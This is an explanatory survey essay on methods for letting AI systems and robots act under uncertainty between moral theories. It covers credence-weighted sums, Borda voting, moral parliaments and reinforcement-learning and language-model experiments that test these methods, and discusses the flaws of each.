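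### Ignoring the extremes

Assuming a common scale, Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is fanatical in the strongest sense. For any set of theories and any credence, however small, one can add theories that have no more than that credence in total and still determine the final ranking. Maximin has the same flaw.

The two proposed replacements are a trimmed mean and the median. The trimmed mean discards the lowest and highest scores for each action, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the limit is 0.1, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. The median is the score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below. It also sends the robot left, and no theory or group of theories with less than half the credence can control it in the way fanaticism requires.

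The median achieves this by ignoring all other theories once one theory has more than half the credence. In the earlier choice between a probable slight wrong and a marginally less probable grave one, the median risks the grave one, which is what weighing stakes was meant to prevent. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may be a serious drawback and lean towards moderate trimming. But with a trimming limit of 0.1, raising the credence in deontology from 0.10 to 0.11 takes it from having no influence on the firefighter robot to completely determining what the robot does.

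MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty, where nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest that Doug could divide his credence between two ways of comparing his theories. If the theories agree on the value of saving a life, the infinite wrongness of lying under absolutism outweighs the lives saved. If they agree on how bad a lie is, saving lives hardly counts under absolutism but matters enormously under utilitarianism. Doug should then lie as long as his credence in this second version of utilitarianism is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. They admit that the first comparison seems more natural.

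How bad the firefighter robot's choice is depends on what 0.01 means. If it is a probability and the common scale is real, going right resembles paying for the asteroid device, and a small chance of a very serious wrong may be a good reason to act. The objection is much stronger if 0.01 is a share of people, as Szabo and colleagues define it, because the views of one per cent then override those of everyone else.

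### Adding an option that nobody wants

When theories only rank actions, none can dominate the decision through huge values, but Borda scores create a different problem. Suppose one theory, with a credence of 0.55, ranks A above B, and another, with a credence of 0.45, ranks B above A. A wins by 0.10 to −0.10. The robot's planner then finds B2, a slightly worse version of B, which both theories rank just below B. B now wins with 0.90, against 0.20 for A and −1.10 for B2, although both theories still rank A and B as they did before and neither puts B2 first. This problem is worse for a machine than for a person, because planning software can generate hundreds of variants of the same act.

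MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, which is divided among the new options if the original is split. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. In their example, Sophie can stop a runaway train by flicking a switch or pushing a large man, or she can do nothing. Without sizes, flicking the switch beats doing nothing 0.50 to 0.40. But if she can flick it left or right, and the direction makes no moral difference, doing nothing wins 0.60 to 0.50. If the two flicks split the original flick's size, flicking wins in both versions, by about 0.17 to 0.13.

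This works for exact duplicates but not always for B2. If A has half the total size and B and B2 have a quarter each, B still wins, by 0.20 to 0.05. A keeps its lead only if B2 takes up less than a tenth of the total, so somebody has to decide how much size to give a slightly worse version of an act.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that removing an option can change which of the others wins. In elections, voters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences, which MacAskill and colleagues point out theories can't do. But a planner can still distort the result by listing many variants of B. For a machine with a narrow job, the designers could score every option against a fixed catalogue of actions, so that a new variant would leave the scores of A and B unchanged.

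### A parliament instead of a points system

In Newberry and Ord's version of the moral parliament, B2 should make no difference. Each delegate has one vote, and all of them prefer B to B2, so nobody has a reason to vote for B2. A wins by 55 to 45 with or without it. The parliament also resists fanaticism, because a theory's number of delegates depends on the credence in it, and delegates who treat every decision as a matter of life and death gain no extra votes.

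Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. She has 0.3 in one that also counts vertebrates and favours the clams, 0.1 in one that counts all animals and favours the curry, and 0.2 in a rule that forbids only pork. The theory she finds most credible recommends the pie, but the clams are the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the theories' delegates to settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it. But this is their judgment of how the bargaining would go, and an engineer would need a model of bargaining to get any answer.

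The parliament can also be inconsistent from one choice to the next. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and one ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. In separate votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A single session covering every decision in a lifetime would avoid this, but it would be too complex to be practical. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless in the way that fanaticism is, too timid, or inconsistent across choices, which makes a solution without drawbacks unlikely.

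### Choosing the voting rule is a moral decision

Somebody has to choose among these methods, and the choice can determine which room the firefighter robot enters. Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing such a rule is itself a moral decision. They mainly oppose the hope that pooling people's preferences could replace moral reasoning. They treat a credence-weighted sum over moral theories as a separate method, uncertainty aggregation, and give it a central role in decisions under moral uncertainty. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a vote among theories is a mistake.

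Baum and Slavkovik's argument shows that the vote isn't neutral. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep any one voter from dictating the result, and rank two options without being affected by a third. Borda scoring fails the last condition, as B2 showed, and a designer who adopts it has decided that this failure is tolerable. If the credences are the shares of people who accept each theory, the vote among theories is a way of pooling people's views, and Baum and Slavkovik's argument applies in full. They also warn that the moral choices are often hard to see when a model learns preferences from data. The voting procedure has one advantage over such a model, which is that its designers have to write down the theories, credences and scores, and critics can dispute each of them.

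Baum and Slavkovik also discuss Amartya Sen's condition that some decisions belong to a particular person. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude images, and other people's views shouldn't override that. A patient who refuses a pill has at least as good a claim to decide for herself. In the four-step procedure, her refusal counts only through the importance each theory gives it, weighted by credence in that theory, so theories that give it little importance can outvote the rest. The designer could place her right to refuse outside the vote, as a fixed limit on what the robot may do. But that would build in one moral principle as if it were certain, which is what Bogosian wanted designers to stop doing.

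## What happened when researchers built and tested the idea

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 37 citations of Bogosian's paper in May 2026. Later authors have mostly cited it for its statement of the problem or for its method. Nallur's survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), cited it on disagreement among philosophers. Ecoffet and Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), called it the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI but noted that it offered no concrete algorithms or experiments. That is a little harsh, since an engineer could program the four steps once somebody supplied the theories' scores, though nobody had yet done so.

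Bogosian's main recommendation hasn't become standard practice. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), people who build artificial moral agents still typically start from one ethical theory and assume it is correct.

### Theories competing for control of an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which behaviour brings the most reward in the long run. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate one for each moral theory. They kept the credences and the merging of comparable theories, but left out theories that only rank actions. Their main change was to handle sequences of actions. A robot that walks towards a switch hasn't harmed anyone yet, so the program has to score that step under each theory by what it will probably lead to, given that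 the other theories will also influence later steps.

The researchers adapted MacAskill's "equal say" into "proportional say", which gives each theory influence in proportion to the credence in it. They tried two voting methods.

In the first, Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with a fixed budget of votes. At every step, the programs spend votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against one another, ideally until none could do better by changing only its own votes.

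Ecoffet and Lehman weighted the votes by credence because weighting the budgets can make the result depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose casting *v* votes uses *v*² of a theory's budget. Utilitarianism, with a budget of 0.6, can cast about 0.77 votes, and deontology, with 0.4, can cast about 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, the two can cast about 0.89 votes between them and outvote utilitarianism, even though they agree with each other about what to do.

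The second method, variance voting, does not allow tactical voting. The agent normalises each theory's long-run scores and adds them up, weighted by credence, much as in Bogosian's last two steps. The standard deviation reflects the average variance across the situations the agent actually meets, which gives a workable answer to what belongs in the general set. This answer is somewhat circular, because the situations an agent meets depend on its choices, which depend on the standard deviations. The standard deviations stabilised in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which they never would.

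The tests used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley away from between one and ten people and towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological one counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track, because the program voting for each theory put all its votes on the action it ranked highest. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the programs saved some votes for the second decision, and the stakes began to affect the result. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the result in both cases.

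In another test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. The table gives Ecoffet and Lehman's scores when ten people are on the track. The totals assume equal credences and, for simplicity, normalise over these three options alone.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −1.30 |
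| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | −0.54 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.24 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but variance voting selected it as a compromise when the credences in the two theories were fairly close. Nash voting almost never did.

Variance voting respects unanimous preferences and lets no theory dictate every result, so by Arrow's theorem an extra option can sometimes change which of the others wins. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this by adding a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Both theories rank it last, yet including it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. With ten people on the track and scores normalised over only the available options, utilitarianism needs a credence just above 0.5 to win without the doomsday action and about 0.77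 with it. The −300 score raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores, so normalisation shrinks the difference between one death and ten.

This is a cardinal version of the problem that the unwanted option B2 caused for Borda scores. An engineer could delete any option that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. The doomsday action didn't affect Nash voting, but they suspect that Nash voting can violate unanimity.

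They also considered choosing a theory by lottery at each step, with chances equal to the credences, but rejected it. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours a catastrophic action, the lottery has a 63 per cent chance of selecting that theory at least once in 1,000 steps.

The experiments are good evidence about how the voting rules behave, because the faults show up even in very simple worlds. But the researchers wrote the scores themselves, so the experiments don't show whether the agents could recognise a moral problem. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* points out that rewards can represent only theories that can be restated in terms of consequences. For example, a ban on pushing someone off a bridge becomes a penalty, which a large enough reward for saving others can outweigh.

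### Groups of people in place of theories

Martinho and colleagues treated each group of people with similar preferences as a moral theory. In a 2017 experiment, 99 Dutch car commuters said whether they supported or opposed each of 16 proposed road schemes. The schemes raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. A statistical model sorted the commuters into three groups. About 65 per cent wanted improvements on every count, above all fewer injuries. Another 22 per cent cared mostly about travel time, and 14 per cent cared only about tax.

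The researchers kept the credence-weighted sum, using each group's share of the population as its credence, but left out Borda scores and normalisation. They compared this "morally uncertain" system with a "morally certain" one that fitted a single set of preferences to all the commuters. Both systems ranked the 16 schemes in the same order. They chose differently in 85 (1.7 per cent) of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of schemes.

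Even that small difference is weak evidence about moral uncertainty. Each group scores a scheme by a weighted sum of the scheme's effects, and an average of such sums is also a weighted sum. A "certain" system that used the average of the groups' weights would therefore always choose the same scheme as the uncertain one. The 85 disagreements arose because the two systems averaged the same commuters in different ways.

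Leaving out normalisation probably mattered little, because the three groups' scores have similar standard deviations over the 16 schemes (about 2.6, 2.6 and 2.2). The usual statistical criterion favoured four or more groups, but Martinho and colleagues chose three because a larger number would be hard to interpret. They prefer the uncertain system partly because it explains the commuters' choices better. This suggests that it describes the commuters' preferences well, but doesn't show that a machine ought to act on those preferences.

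In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) worked from MacAskill's voting proposal rather than Bogosian's paper. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should hit when its brakes fail, and analysed the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 of their dilemmas. Three of the study's six moral principles were utilitarian and required the car to save the most lives of any species, the most human lives or the most years of human life. The other three were deontological. One required the car to sacrifice its passengers before pedestrians, another added that it should not swerve if sacrificing passengers was impossible, and the last protected pedestrians crossing legally.

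For each respondent, the researchers calculated the share of choices that clearly fitted each principle and treated these shares as credences. They used the credences to fill a simulated parliament of 100 delegates, which decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by Borda voting or by following the largest group. They measured success by how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated.

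Borda voting seemed to do well on average, but the results varied so much between dilemmas that Kuilman and colleagues declined to call it better. They thought even a statistically significant advantage would be misleading. The scores depend on how the researchers turned each principle into a formula. The researchers left out virtue ethics because they couldn't formalise it well, so people who think about ethics in that way had no delegates. The dilemmas also offered only two options, whereas a real car would face a range of actions and probabilities of injury. A method that does well on average could still behave unacceptably in a rare case.

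Because it used only two options, the experiment also couldn't test the main attraction of Borda voting, which is its ability to find a compromise among three or more options. With two options, Borda voting and majority voting should pick the same winner unless they treat indifferent delegates differently.

The credences are also doubtful. Saving five adults instead of one is consistent with all three utilitarian principles, whatever the person's reason. Even with perfect credences, a car might misapply a principle. Kuilman and colleagues imagine a car that has learned to treat "halfway across the crosswalk" as "legally crossing the road" because its training data contained no counterexamples.

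### The closest implementation

Takeshita and colleagues came closest to building what Bogosian described. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa-v3 on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined their scores using his four steps. Bogosian had suggested, as one option, setting credences by how many philosophers support each theory. Surveyed philosophers were split roughly equally, so the researchers gave the three models equal weight.

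The theories were only approximate. The utilitarian examples came from crowdworkers who had judged the well-being of the person in a sentence, not of everyone affected. The deontological score was the model's estimated probability that an act was permissible for a human. For virtue ethics, the model chose the character trait that best matched the act from a list of 695, and the score was how positive or negative the word for that trait was.

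The combined system was right 82.3 per cent of the time on a test of commonsense moral judgments. Of the single-theory models, the deontology model scored 71.5 per cent, the utilitarianism model 76.5 per cent and the virtue ethics model 77.1 per cent. None of these three had been trained on the commonsense examples.

The improvement may have little to do with ethics, because combining imperfect classifiers usually helps if they make different mistakes. Three classifiers that are each right 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would be right about 84 per cent of the time by majority vote. The test is also an odd measure of success for a method whose supposed advantage is that it can correct common sense. As Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge, it didn't cover controversial or politically divisive topics, where uncertainty between theories matters most.

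Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined system with Delphi, the model trained on everyday moral judgments. Of 20 pairs of actions, 16 gave enough context to judge. The students agreed with the combined system on 14 and with Delphi on 13. One student said the combined system would help a non-expert think through a moral question, and the other two said neither system would. All three said that neither would help an expert. Their main complaint was that the systems gave no reasons. The researchers had expected the separate verdicts of the three theories to serve as a kind of explanation, but labelling a verdict "utilitarian" doesn't explain why the act is better.

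The comparison with Delphi couldn't test how the procedure weighs stakes, because normalising over only two actions removes differences in stakes, as it did for the firefighter robot. With equal credences and no ties, the four steps then reduce to a majority vote among three models. A test of Bogosian's full proposal would need more options or a wider general set, and preferably unequal credences.

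### Arguments instead of votes

More recently, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) changed the procedure itself by replacing credences with a ranking of moral theories. The people who approve a system, such as its owners or regulators, set the ranking. A higher-ranked theory takes priority over a lower one, and a tie can express uncertainty between the tied theories.

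To choose between plans, their program adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of judging a decision by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. For every outcome of every plan, the program builds an argument that the plan was right. A rival plan yields an objection if, according to some theory, its outcome was better and it was the better plan in expectation. The second condition means that bad luck alone doesn't count against a decision. For each plan, the program multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the lowest total.

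The test case was Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal is likely to die without it, and Carla runs a smaller risk if he takes hers. One theory counted only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. When the two ranked equally, the program chose theft, with an objection score of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranked first, the program had Hal wait at home. Adding an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally with the other two theories, raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the plan. With a theory that allowed theft with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could, and the score fell to 0.147. Carla's welfare ranked lower in that run, so the compensation may not account for the whole drop.

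This approach avoids fanaticism based on enormous scores, because an objection depends on which outcome is better, not on how much better. But for the same reason, a slightly worse outcome can count as heavily as a disaster. Another problem is that splitting a theory into two versions that agree about Hal and Carla doubles the theory's influence, because each version raises its own objections.

The program took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory it needs to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The method might answer the philosophy students' complaint better than a weighted sum does, because an inquiry could examine the objections one by one.

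### Credences that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, keep the credence-weighted sum but let the circumstances alter the credences. They imagine a firefighter robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which would save many lives if the blockade lasts. The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast is unreliable.

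Suppose the initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. When the robot evaluates the left room, Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1, then rescale both credences so that they add up to 1. The credence in utilitarianism falls to about 0.13 for that room but stays at 0.6 for the other, so the same theory can have different credences for different actions.

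They prove that this can make the robot choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In their example, one form of utilitarianism scores the left and right rooms 1 and 0, and another scores them 4 and 3. The credences in the two forms are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted totals are 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right although both theories score the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, and argue that the result isn't necessarily a fault.

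But the example depends on where each theory's zero is set. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, the difference between the rooms stays the same, but the totals become 1 and 0 and the robot goes left. With ordinary credences, such a shift could never change the robot's choice. The paradox is therefore a problem only for theories that share a meaningful zero as well as a common unit, which is even more than the plain sum requires. An unreliable forecast also seems to fit more naturally in the utilitarian score, because doubt about how long a blockade will last is doubt about a fact and gives no reason to think utilitarianism less likely to be true.

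### Language models as judges

All these systems need a way to score actions, and researchers have begun to use large language models for this. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, first train a reinforcement-learning agent on its task and then fine-tune its ethical behaviour with feedback from a language model instead of people. This avoids having to write a reward by hand for every situation, a task Ecoffet and Lehman had identified as a substantial challenge. It also makes the agent's ethics depend on how well the language model represents each moral view.

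*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to combine the moral judgments of several language models, each of which may have its own biases. The method forms a consensus from the models' scores, then adjusts how the models that differ most from it represent particular moral theories. Bogosian's procedure starts from disagreement between theories, whereas this one treats a model's disagreement with the consensus as a sign that the model represents a theory incorrectly. That is reasonable if most of the models represent the theory correctly, but if they share a mistake, the adjustment will spread it.

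Other designs leave the choice of theory to whoever sets up the system. The debate system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) supports several ethical frameworks, including Kantian deontology, rule consequentialism, virtue ethics and care ethics, which bases moral judgment on relationships and responsibilities. Selecting one makes the moral assumption visible, but the system still relies on a single theory, which Bogosian argued against.

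A language model's confidence in its answer can't replace credences in moral theories, because a model could be highly confident that an act is wrong either because every theory condemns it or because its answer reflects only one theory. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident and that researchers have done little to measure the models' uncertainty in moral dilemmas.

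It is also unclear whether a model can apply one theory consistently. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines this by varying the prompt while keeping the moral conflict the same. Consistency matters for any vote among theories. If rewording a question about the patient's pill changes the deontological score, the care robot might act differently even though the facts, theories and credences are the same.
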